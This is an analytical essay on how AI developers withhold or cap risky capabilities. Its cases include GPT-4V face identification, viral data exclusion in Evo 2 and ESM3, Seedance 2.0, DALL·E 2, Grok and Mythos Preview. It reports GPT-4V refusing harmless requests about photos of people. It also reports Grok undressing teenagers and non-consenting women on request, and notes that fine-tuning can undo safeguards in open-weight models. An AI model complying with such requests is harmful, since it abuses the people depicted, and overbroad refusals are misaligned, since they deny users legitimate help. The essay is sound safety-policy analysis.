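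A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or comes out of it. OpenAI added one to GPT-4V that reads the text in an uploaded image and screens it much like typed text. With the model's training and the extra safeguards combined, the system refused every request in OpenAI's set of screenshots. Filters are also used in biology. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a model trained on viruses, notes that the website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not make predictions for certain viral proteins.

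A developer can also leave data out of training so that the model never properly learns the ability. This matters most for models with open weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that people who have the weights can remove a filter and easily undo refusal training. They report that strict data exclusion has so far been the hardest safeguard to undo.

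| Method | What happens to the ability | How firmly it holds | How the developer reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model keeps it but declines to use it | Fairly well on a hosted model, poorly with open weights | By retraining the model |
| Filter | The model keeps it behind a separate check | As well as the check recognises bad requests, and not at all with open weights | By switching the filter off, for everyone or for chosen users |
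| Data exclusion | The model never learns it well | Most firmly, though not permanently | By training on the missing data |

Excluding data from training is the firmest of these methods but also the slowest to correct, because the company has to train the model again to supply knowledge it left out. A company that hosts its model can quickly change a filter that blocks the wrong thing. A filter is therefore usually the better choice for a hosted product, since the company will learn from users and may change its mind. With open weights, data exclusion is the only one of these methods that offers much protection.

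### GPT-4V and the people in photographs

The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 misused for facial recognition* reported in 2023 that GPT-4V could recognise prominent people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, but not people with few photographs on the internet. OpenAI worried about privacy, privacy laws, and biased judgements about people's appearance.

Blind people had the most to gain from the same ability. In March 2023, Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, began testing an app that used GPT-4V to describe photographs taken on a phone. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people took part in the pilot, which ran until early August. By September, the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

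In the pilot, the app made ordinary mistakes, such as confidently describing a dish that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street. Testers also repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves, but OpenAI was reluctant to meet this demand. One tester said that descriptions of relatives, some of whom had died, had been "incredible".

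OpenAI restricted this function while the tests were still running. The Decoder reported that the app kept describing people's surroundings but stopped describing the people and blurred their faces. ID Tech Wire reported in *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, was disappointed to lose information about faces, and that the model would still identify public figures.

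The rule was stricter when OpenAI released GPT-4V widely in September 2023. The model was supposed to refuse to identify anyone in a photograph or say whether two photographs showed the same person. It was also supposed to refuse most questions about traits such as age and race, and any question the picture could not answer, such as what job a woman has. In OpenAI's internal tests, it refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone and never identified anyone correctly. At that rate, a million requests could still produce almost 20,000 answers, and a few of those could be correct even though none were in the tests.

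OpenAI was designing a compromise for Be My Eyes in which the app would describe faces without naming anyone. The company hoped to let blind people identify others "someday" and asked publicly whether they should get special consideration. It did not say when it would lift the restriction or what evidence would settle the question.

The restriction during the pilot was probably wider than it needed to be, because testers mostly asked for descriptions of people, whereas a stalker wants a name. OpenAI accepted this distinction when it proposed the compromise, but teaching a model to observe it is hard. In *GPT-4 with Vision prompts involving people*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes asking the model to select photographs of a person with grey hair and glasses from a collection. The model replied that it could not help with requests involving real people, although it would still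 favour photographs in which everyone looked at the camera. OpenAI called its refusals "fairly broad but imperfect".

The benefit of holding back the function is harder to judge. Clearview AI and PimEyes, two face-search services, could already identify people from fine details, and The Decoder considered them far more capable than GPT-4V. Someone determined to identify a stranger therefore lost little when OpenAI withheld the function. But, as with voice cloning, opportunists would have come across a function inside ChatGPT much more easily than a specialist service.

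OpenAI collected some evidence on how many people wanted the function. More than a thousand developers tested GPT-4V over three months, and the company checked samples of their requests from July and August 2023 for attempts to identify people. It reported that 20% of the sampled requests asked for a general explanation or description of an image. This figure combines questions about what or where something was with questions about who somebody was, so it doesn't show how often users asked the model to identify people.

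### Evo 2, ESM3 and the missing viruses

A company that hosts a model can keep adjusting its refusals, but the researchers who built Evo 2 planned to give their model away. Evo 2 is a genome model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. A team led by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released it in 2025 with the training code and data. Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation in a human gene is likely to cause disease.

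Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from every domain of life, but they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants. They explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they did not want an open model to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

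Evo 2's developers then checked whether the exclusion had worked. The model predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. When red teams tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

EvolutionaryScale, an American company, took a similar precaution with ESM3, a model of proteins. It trained ESM3-open, the small version whose weights it published, on data without viral proteins or proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins was 0.17, down from 0.28 in an equivalent model trained on the full data. For other proteins it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. By this measure,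 the filtering removed much of an already modest ability and left the rest of the model almost intact.

Maiwald and colleagues later found that leaving out viral data was moderately effective but not durable, because further training could restore the lost performance. Brixi and colleagues had warned of this when they released Evo 2. Excluding data is still the best way to hold back one function of an open-weights model, but it does not make an open release equivalent to a hosted one.

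The exclusion also makes some medical research harder. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes how BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to study the coronavirus. Their version flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Scientists doing similar work with a model that was not trained on viruses start at a disadvantage. Evo 2's exclusion also covers viruses that infect only crops or livestock, so it affects agricultural research that may have little to do with human disease.

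Other teams have set different limits. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built for studying viruses. Its developers judged the risk to people to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. This suggests that a narrower exclusion might sometimes be enough, although a developer cautious about animal viruses that could spread to people would exclude more.

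### Seedance 2.0 and the voice from a photograph

OpenAI and the Evo 2 team chose what to withhold before a wide release, while ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, chose after members of the public had started using its model. *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026) describes the model, which generates video and sound together from text, images, audio and video.

ByteDance opened a trial of the model on Saturday 7 February 2026. On Monday, Pan Tianhong, who runs the Chinese video channel Mediastorm, posted a demonstration that he called "terrifying". He had uploaded a photograph of his face, and the model had produced a voice very close to his own. CGTN (2026) reported that he told viewers he had not supplied a recording or any text.

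That evening, a blogger published a message from a ByteDance employee to a group of creators. It said that the model had drawn far more attention than expected and no longer accepted material showing real people as its main reference, according to ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026). Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* dates the official launch to Thursday, so ByteDance suspended the function two days after the trial began and three days before the launch. CGTN dates the release to Monday, which would be the same day as the suspension.

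Some reports misdescribe what ByteDance suspended. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) suggests that the company had built a tool for deriving voices from faces, but the notice it quotes bans realistic photos and videos of people as references and does not mention voices. The ban blocked the input that had led to the cloned voice, but it also stopped people from using photographs of others for silent or harmless videos.

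Pan's simpler explanation for the voice was that ByteDance had trained the model on his company's videos. This is plausible, because the model also generated a building that looked like his company's offices, which nobody could infer from a face. If he is right, the model had recognised a well-known man and reproduced what it had learned about him. It probably could not have done the same for a stranger, but the reports do not describe anyone testing this.

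Pan's explanation also implies that blocking uploads doesn't remove what the model has learned about famous people, so a user who finds another way to specify one of them might still get the right voice. To remove that knowledge, ByteDance would have had to retrain the model without the videos, which it could not have done in two days.

The company made one exception, letting people put themselves in a video if they first recorded their face and voice for a live check. The exception gives the function back to the users with the best claim to it, and the check serves the same purpose as the consent statement OpenAI requires for voice cloning.

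Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) interpreted the ban as pre-emptive, and the public record supports this. ByteDance imposed the ban in response to a persuasive demonstration. The OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026) noted in March, when the company began to offer the model abroad through its video editor CapCut, that nobody had yet reported actual harm.

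### Guessing which function is dangerous

A partial hold protects people only if the developer withholds the right function. In the earlier example, a capability is worth 10 in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 200. Suppose one function provides 10% of the benefit and causes 80% of the expected loss. The developer might instead withhold a harmless-looking function that provides 10% of the benefit and causes 10% of the expected loss. This would give up the same benefit but leave 90% of the expected loss in place instead of 20%.

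| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Partial hold on the dangerous function | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Partial hold on the wrong function | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Full hold while the truth emerges | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If the developer could learn the truth by waiting, a partial hold is better than a full hold only when the developer has at least a 64% chance (9 ÷ 14) of picking the right function to hold back. If waiting would reveal nothing, a full hold is worth 0, and even a poor guess is better. These figures assume that the developer cannot change its choice later and that the hold works perfectly.

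OpenAI and the Evo 2 team had good reasons to be confident in their guesses. Face-search services already existed, so OpenAI knew what identifying strangers could lead to, and a model that designs human viruses could obviously be dangerous. The harm from Seedance 2.0 was less obvious. Impersonation was a familiar danger by 2026, but a company that thinks of voice cloning as something people do with recordings may not think to check whether it can be done with photographs. This is a particular problem in new modalities, where the danger can come from how two inputs or outputs interact.

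ByteDance could have found the problem just as Pan did, by uploading a famous creator's photograph and listening to the result. The mistake was also fairly easy to correct, because ByteDance hosted the model and could block the uploads at once. If the Evo 2 team had overlooked a dangerous group of organisms, it could have published a better model, but the old one would have remained in circulation. A developer therefore needs to be much more confident that it has held back the right function when it releases open weights than when it launches a hosted product.

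### Lost uses and unmet demand

The function a developer most wants to withhold is often valuable for the same reason it is dangerous. A blind person and a stalker may both want to know who is in a photograph, and a vaccine researcher needs a model that understands viruses. Withholding such a function can have little effect on the average user while depriving a few people of most of what they wanted from the product. A developer that judges the decision by the share of requests blocked will underestimate this loss.

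A company can reduce the loss more easily with a hosted product, because it can set different rules for different users. ByteDance's live check lets people use their own likeness, and OpenAI could give Be My Eyes permissions that other customers lacked. An organisation that publishes the weights of a model trained without viral data can't make exceptions in that model, though it can offer a separate hosted model to vetted researchers.

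Critics can also object that a wide release draws attention to the withheld function. Millions of people saw Pan's demonstration, and any rival that watched it learned that there was an audience for realistic videos of real people. One rival, Kling AI, had already launched its own new video models on 5 February. A company that withholds a function may then lose customers to a less careful competitor without preventing much harm.

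These cases only weakly support that objection. Clearview AI and PimEyes were selling face search before OpenAI withheld it, so GPT-4V did not create the demand for it. Seedance 2.0 drew attention mostly for what it could do before the restriction. Quietly withholding the function would have revealed less, which is a reason for developers to find such functions before the public does.

If the developer hosts the product, holding back one function also lets it count the requests it turns away, which it couldn't do if it held back the whole product. For example, a company that blocks face identification in a released product can measure how often people ask for it. The count will combine requests from blind users, stalkers and curious people, and people who know about the rule may not ask. Still, it gives the developer some information about public demand before it decides whether to restore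 the function, and for whom.

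## Capped access: image generation and image editing

To find out what people would do with a function, a company has to give some of them access to it, because a count of blocked requests does not show this. A cap keeps the number of people with access small.

Image generators offer a rare comparison because several companies had much the same capability in 2022 and handled it differently. OpenAI capped access to DALL·E 2 for about six months, Google withheld two similar models, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. In December 2025, the social network X made an image editor available to all its users at once.

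### What a cap lets a developer count

To calculate a rate of harm, a developer needs the number of harmful uses and the total number of uses. The host of a capped service can get the total from its request log. To estimate the number of harmful uses, it usually runs an automatic detector over the log and has people check what the detector flags.

Suppose the detector flags 50 of every 100,000 images and reviewers confirm 15 of them as violations. The confirmed rate is 0.015%, and 70% of the flags were false alarms. The developer can also estimate how many reviewers it would need for ten times as many users. To estimate how many violations the detector missed, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the images it did not flag. By the rule of three, even a sample of 10,000 images with no violations would be compatible with a missed rate of up to 0.03%, twice the confirmed rate.

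Widening access in steps lets the developer compare the rate of detected violations before and after each step. If the rate stays the same when a service grows from 1,000 users to 10,000, the new users probably behave like the first group. If it rises, the developer can stop while the numbers are still small. The comparison works only if the detector and the rules stay the same between steps. A responsible developer will be improving both, which gives better protection but makes some of this evidence unusable.

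A cap also makes bans more effective. Someone who has waited months for an account and then loses it can't easily open another.

### DALL·E 2 from 200 users to 1.5 million

DALL·E 2 could produce images from a written description and edit pictures that users uploaded. The obvious dangers were faked photographs of real people and sexual or violent images. OpenAI had no record of how often people would make such images, because earlier generators had been too crude to provide one.

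| Step in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | What OpenAI asked for, changed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | Asked users to flag problem images and not to share realistic ones with faces |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waitlist | Improved its text filters and its detection of violations |
| July | A million people invited from the waitlist, with a charge for heavier use | Rejected uploads with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures |
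| September | Anyone who signed up | Reported 1.5 million users making 2 million images a day |

OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the second step to April and the third to June, but the company announced them on 18 May and 20 July.

The early users were good at finding one kind of problem, biased images, because even well-behaved testers run into bias in ordinary use. They flagged such images, and in July OpenAI changed how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter" that did not specify a race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were then 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

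OpenAI also expanded access in very uneven steps. At 1,000 people a week, it could have added only about 9,000 from the waitlist between its May and July announcements. It then invited a million, roughly a hundred times as many. The invitations went out over several weeks, so the company could have paused them, but it could learn most of what it would about strangers only after it had decided to let them in.

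OpenAI also never said what would have made it pause. Jang (2022) wrote in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company hoped to admit people faster as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system, but did not tie this to any specific rate of violations.

### What the 0.015% measures

By 18 May, users had created more than 3 million images. Jang reported that, of the images people downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. Confirmed violations therefore made up less than 0.015% of downloaded or publicly shared images.

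The flag rate covers only images that users downloaded or shared, and OpenAI did not say how many of the 3 million those were. If users had downloaded or shared every image, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and fewer than 450 confirmed violations, so the true numbers must have been lower still.

The figure leaves out images that users looked at and abandoned, which probably did little harm to anyone else. It also leaves out requests that the filters refused, so it measures what got through the filters, not how many people wanted to misuse the system. It counts only the violations OpenAI detected. Jang did not mention any check of unflagged images, so nobody outside the company can say how many violations OpenAI missed.

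The bigger weakness is that the figure comes from the most carefully chosen users. A stepwise release is supposed to show whether such a rate holds as access widens, so OpenAI could have corrected this by publishing the rate again after each step. In September it announced that real-world use had led to more robust filters and new ways of detecting misuse, but it never published a new rate. If the old rate had still applied, and users had downloaded or shared all 2 million images a day, there would have been up to 1,000 flags and 300 confirmed violations daily, which a review team could manage.

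### Google's hold and Stability AI's open weights

Google announced two text-to-image models in 2022, Imagen in May and Parti in June. Human raters in Google's tests preferred Imagen's images to DALL·E 2's. Google published papers and sample images but withheld the models. It cited the risk of misuse, as well as the pornography, racist language and stereotypes in training data collected from the web. It wanted better safeguards before release but did not say how good they had to be.

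In November 2022, Google announced a very limited version of Imagen in a test app that let people design imaginary cities and cartoon monsters. Restricting what people can use a tool for in this way is quite safe, but for the same reason it reveals very little about what they would do with a general image generator.

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. The code came with a filter for sexual images, which anyone running the model could switch off. People OpenAI had banned or not yet admitted could then use a comparable tool at home.

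OpenAI dropped its waitlist the following month and credited its improved safety systems, which may have been the main reason. But the waitlist had also become less useful, because anyone with a good graphics card could now generate images without OpenAI, and OpenAI was losing customers because of it. More than a million people had been waiting for DALL·E 2 by July, and the cap delayed access for most of them by a few months.

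### What people did with open image models

Users of open image models soon learned to adapt them, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on file instead of changing the whole model. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that a LoRA can reproduce a particular child's likeness from as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes of training.

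In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted almost 35,000 add-ons of this kind on two popular public sites, all made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the add-ons, 96% depicted women. Some of the subjects were celebrities, while others had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many of the makers signalled that their add-ons were meant for sexual pictures, though some add-ons must have had harmless uses, and the download count doesn't show how many abusive images people made.

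The worst harm, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, took longer to appear. The Internet Watch Foundation began monitoring this material in early 2023 and found its first examples that spring. It found 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos it saw that did not involve AI.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that staff assess each image and video against the threshold for criminal material. The items in these counts are therefore confirmed, but the total also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. Realistic images and videos together came to 8,029 in 2025, only 14% more than the year before, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the charity counted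 both years in the same way, still images fell from about 7,000 to under 4,600 while videos rose sharply. Offenders seem to have moved to video as soon as it became realistic.

Anyone who measured the harm from AI video in 2024 would have found almost none. A forecast for 2025 based on that result would have been far too low, because the models improved.

The charity does not report which model made each item, so its figures can't show how much of this began with Stable Diffusion. The offenders it quotes are delighted that their tools are "uncensored" and can be fine-tuned, which suggests they run the models themselves. But the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (January 2026) described a forum whose users said they had made such images with Grok, a hosted product.

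### Grok's image editing on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owned X at the time. Users could reply to someone else's photograph on X, tag Grok's account and ask for a change. The edited picture then appeared publicly under the original post.

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that Grok's feature for altering real photographs launched on 29 December 2025. The surge in images began two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

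Three outside groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew 20,000 at random from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). An AI tool classified 12,995 of the 20,000 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), a study for the European research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud had a Google model describe 20,000 images and checked 100 by hand.

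| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | The New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 |
| What counted | Realistic images of anyone in a sexual position, underwear, swimwear or similar | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini |
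| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | None given |

Sampling error is a minor problem. The campaign group sampled 20,000 random images, so its total of 3,002,712 is accurate to within about 30,000, as long as the AI tool classified the images correctly. Its estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children rests on only 101 cases, so the corresponding range is about 19,000 to 28,000.

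The definition of "sexualized" matters much more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group counted swimwear, so an ordinary beach photograph could qualify, and that it used an AI tool to count. The group did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell edited photographs from invented people, or know whether the subject had agreed or was already wearing a bikini. The New York Times estimate is lower partly because it covers only women and two fewer days. It also assumes that the first and last days of the surge resembled the week in between.

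Bouchaud's study partly fills the gap about consent. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. Those figures include people who were only asking the chatbot a question, so they don't directly measure non-consensual editing. Bouchaud also read some of the requests, and describes men asking Grok to undress teenage girls who had posted pictures of themselves. Grok complied in all of the examples he describes.

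In all three estimates, roughly half of what Grok posted was sexual or close to it. The estimates are imperfect, but no plausible correction would lower that share enough to call the misuse rare.

### What each restriction changed

X first responded on 3 January, when Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, but the images continued to appear.

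On 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. This cap came late and selected users by willingness to pay, and subscribers could still use Grok to undress anyone they chose in images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. CIR's *Grok'd*, an analysis by investigators who study online abuse, says the change had one advantage, because people who have given billing details are easier to identify and ban.

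On 14 or 15 January, X added a filter and announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had already fallen from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January, so X had probably begun introducing the filter earlier. Conger and colleagues found that after the change Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

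A rough calculation can separate the effects of the paywall and the filter. During the surge, Grok posted about 490,000 images a day. If subscribers had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, 22% of that volume would have remained, or about 108,000 images a day. At the New York Times rate, about 44,000 of them would have been sexualised pictures of women. A filter that cut the sexual share from a half to a tenth would have removed four-fifths of the sexualised images even without a paywall. The two measures together would have left about 4% of them. The real effects are harder to separate, because the filter came after the paywall and subscribers may have different tastes from other users.

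Neither measure covered Grok's own website and app. When CIR's analysts visited the site after the paywall went up, it did not require a login, payment card or proof of age, and a staff member was able to edit a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini. AI Forensics reported on 20 January that people could still make sexualised images with Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters later found Grok would produce them even when the user said the subject had not consented.

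### Where the investigations stand

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. On the same day, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, announced an investigation into whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

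The case has narrowed since then. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, leaving only X under investigation. Two weeks later it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that on 14 October the regulator set aside the part of the investigation about children's access to pornography, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding. It planned another update before the end of 2026.

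On 26 January, the European Commission announced a separate case about whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). That case was also unresolved in early December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the law assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

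X changed the product within about two weeks, under pressure from the press, the public and several governments. But eleven months after the images appeared, neither regulator had decided whether X broke the law. A developer that relies on regulators to correct a bad release should expect the correction to come late.

### Why the two rates can't be divided

The ratio of Grok's 65% to DALL·E 2's 0.015%, which is more than 4,000, is meaningless as a comparison of how harmful the two were.

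OpenAI's reviewers confirmed policy violations only among images its detector had flagged, whereas the Center for Countering Digital Hate used software to look for revealing clothes and sexual poses in every image in a random sample. OpenAI calculated its rate as a share of the images people had downloaded or shared, and the Center used the images Grok had posted in public. DALL·E 2's users had been selected to try a research preview, while Grok's included anyone who had joined the trend, then at its peak, of using it to undress strangers in images. OpenAI was also reporting on its own product, while the Center was reporting on another company's.

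Grok's rate was probably higher than DALL·E 2's, but the size of the difference is less certain. If OpenAI had caught only one violation in a hundred, the true rate for DALL·E 2 would have been up to 1.5%, still less than a twentieth of the lowest estimate for Grok. Accounting for the different definitions could reduce the difference further, but probably would not eliminate it.

The comparison can't show that the cap was responsible, because DALL·E 2 also had filters, users chosen by OpenAI, and a rule against sharing realistic faces, and was a weaker model. Other evidence suggests that the filter mattered more than the cap for this kind of abuse. CIR points out that ChatGPT, which filters prompts, and Google's image editor Nano Banana, which prohibits sexually explicit content, have been far less visibly abused at scale. Neither is limited to a small number of users. They don't post their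 images in public, so some abuse could go unseen, but hundreds of thousands of sexual pictures a day would be hard to hide.

Filtering would not have been difficult either. CIR collected 1,625 requests for abusive edits made in one hour on 7 January. It searched by keyword, so the sample can't show how common abuse was, but more than half of the requests used similar or repeated phrases whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone. A list of blocked phrases would have stopped many of them on the first day. It would not have stopped determined users, since CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes on 9 January to find two workarounds that people were using to make illegal images of children.

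### What a small trial would have shown xAI

By the end of 2025, image editing had a record of harm. Some people had been using Stable Diffusion to sexualise pictures of women and children for three years. AI Forensics reports that requests on X to undress people increased throughout December, and that on 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. A chatbot's apology doesn't prove that anyone at xAI had noticed the problem, but the post was public and staff could have seen it.

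A cap would still have been useful for checking whether the safeguards worked, and the trial could have been tiny. Even if only 5% of its images had been sexual, a reviewer looking at 100 random images would have had a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one that was. This works for any harm that is common and obvious in the output, and it takes far fewer images than learning the same thing from several million.

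Reviewing images takes staff, however. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of users. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day during the surge. Checking those alone, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 70 people working eight-hour shifts. A cap lets a company keep the number of users in proportion to its reviewers. X had no such limit, and it added the paywall when the backlog was already in the millions.

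The public feed made the abuse worse, and neither a cap nor a filter addresses that. On most image generators, a harasser has to make a picture and then find somewhere to post it. On X, the picture appeared immediately beneath the victim's own post, where her followers could see it and other users could copy the request. Tools for making sexual fakes already existed, but one of the largest forums for such fakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, Conger and colleagues report, while Grok posted over a million images in little more than a week. Videos and stills are not equivalent, but the gap supports the earlier inference from voice cloning that convenience creates abuse that would not otherwise have occurred. xAI could have delivered edited pictures privately, which would have removed the instant audience without refusing any requests.

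But the same feed is the reason outsiders could measure the harm. Researchers counted Grok's public images within days, with no help from the company. Only xAI knows how many pictures people make privately on Grok's website, so AI Forensics had to rely on about 2,000 conversations it could analyse. The overwhelming majority of that content showed nudity or sexual activity, and it was far more explicit than anything in the public feed.

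## Capped access to give defenders time: finding software flaws

OpenAI learned from its cap on DALL·E 2 how a small group of people used an image generator. In April 2026, Anthropic capped access to Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason. The model could find and exploit software flaws, and it was clear without a trial that criminals would want it. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to fix its flaws before attackers had an equally good tool.

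### What Mythos Preview could do

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and its skill at security came from its skill with code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, ranked it above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

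Mythos Preview's biggest advance over earlier models was in writing exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw. When Anthropic tested this on flaws in the Firefox browser, its previous model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) thought the caution was justified, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention. He traced the OpenBSD repair in the public code and confirmed that the surrounding lines were up to 27 years old. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, so the case for a cap did not depend only on Anthropic's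 word.

### Who got access

Anthropic named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

The company did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped to release equally capable models later, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not say how well those safeguards would have to work.

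On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where an attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which was sensible because an intruder in a partner's systems might be able to use the model.

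### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and Anthropic published figures on what happened to the flaws afterwards.

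| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The checkers agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The flaws the model identified were usually real, but many were less serious than it rated them. If the checked flaws are typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws are serious, and maintainers had patched about 2% of that number. The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without checking, because they preferred that.

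The figure of 75 makes progress look slower than it was. Anthropic had sent many of the reports only recently, and by convention maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports when Glasswing began, and many of those reports were good.

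Companies repairing their own code were faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. Anthropic did not say how serious these flaws were, so the two counts are not directly comparable. They still suggest that many open-source projects needed more staff at least as much as a better model.

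### A public version and a government order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block requests related to hacking, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. This combined a partial hold with a cap, since everyone could use the model for ordinary work but only vetted defenders could use it for work related to hacking.

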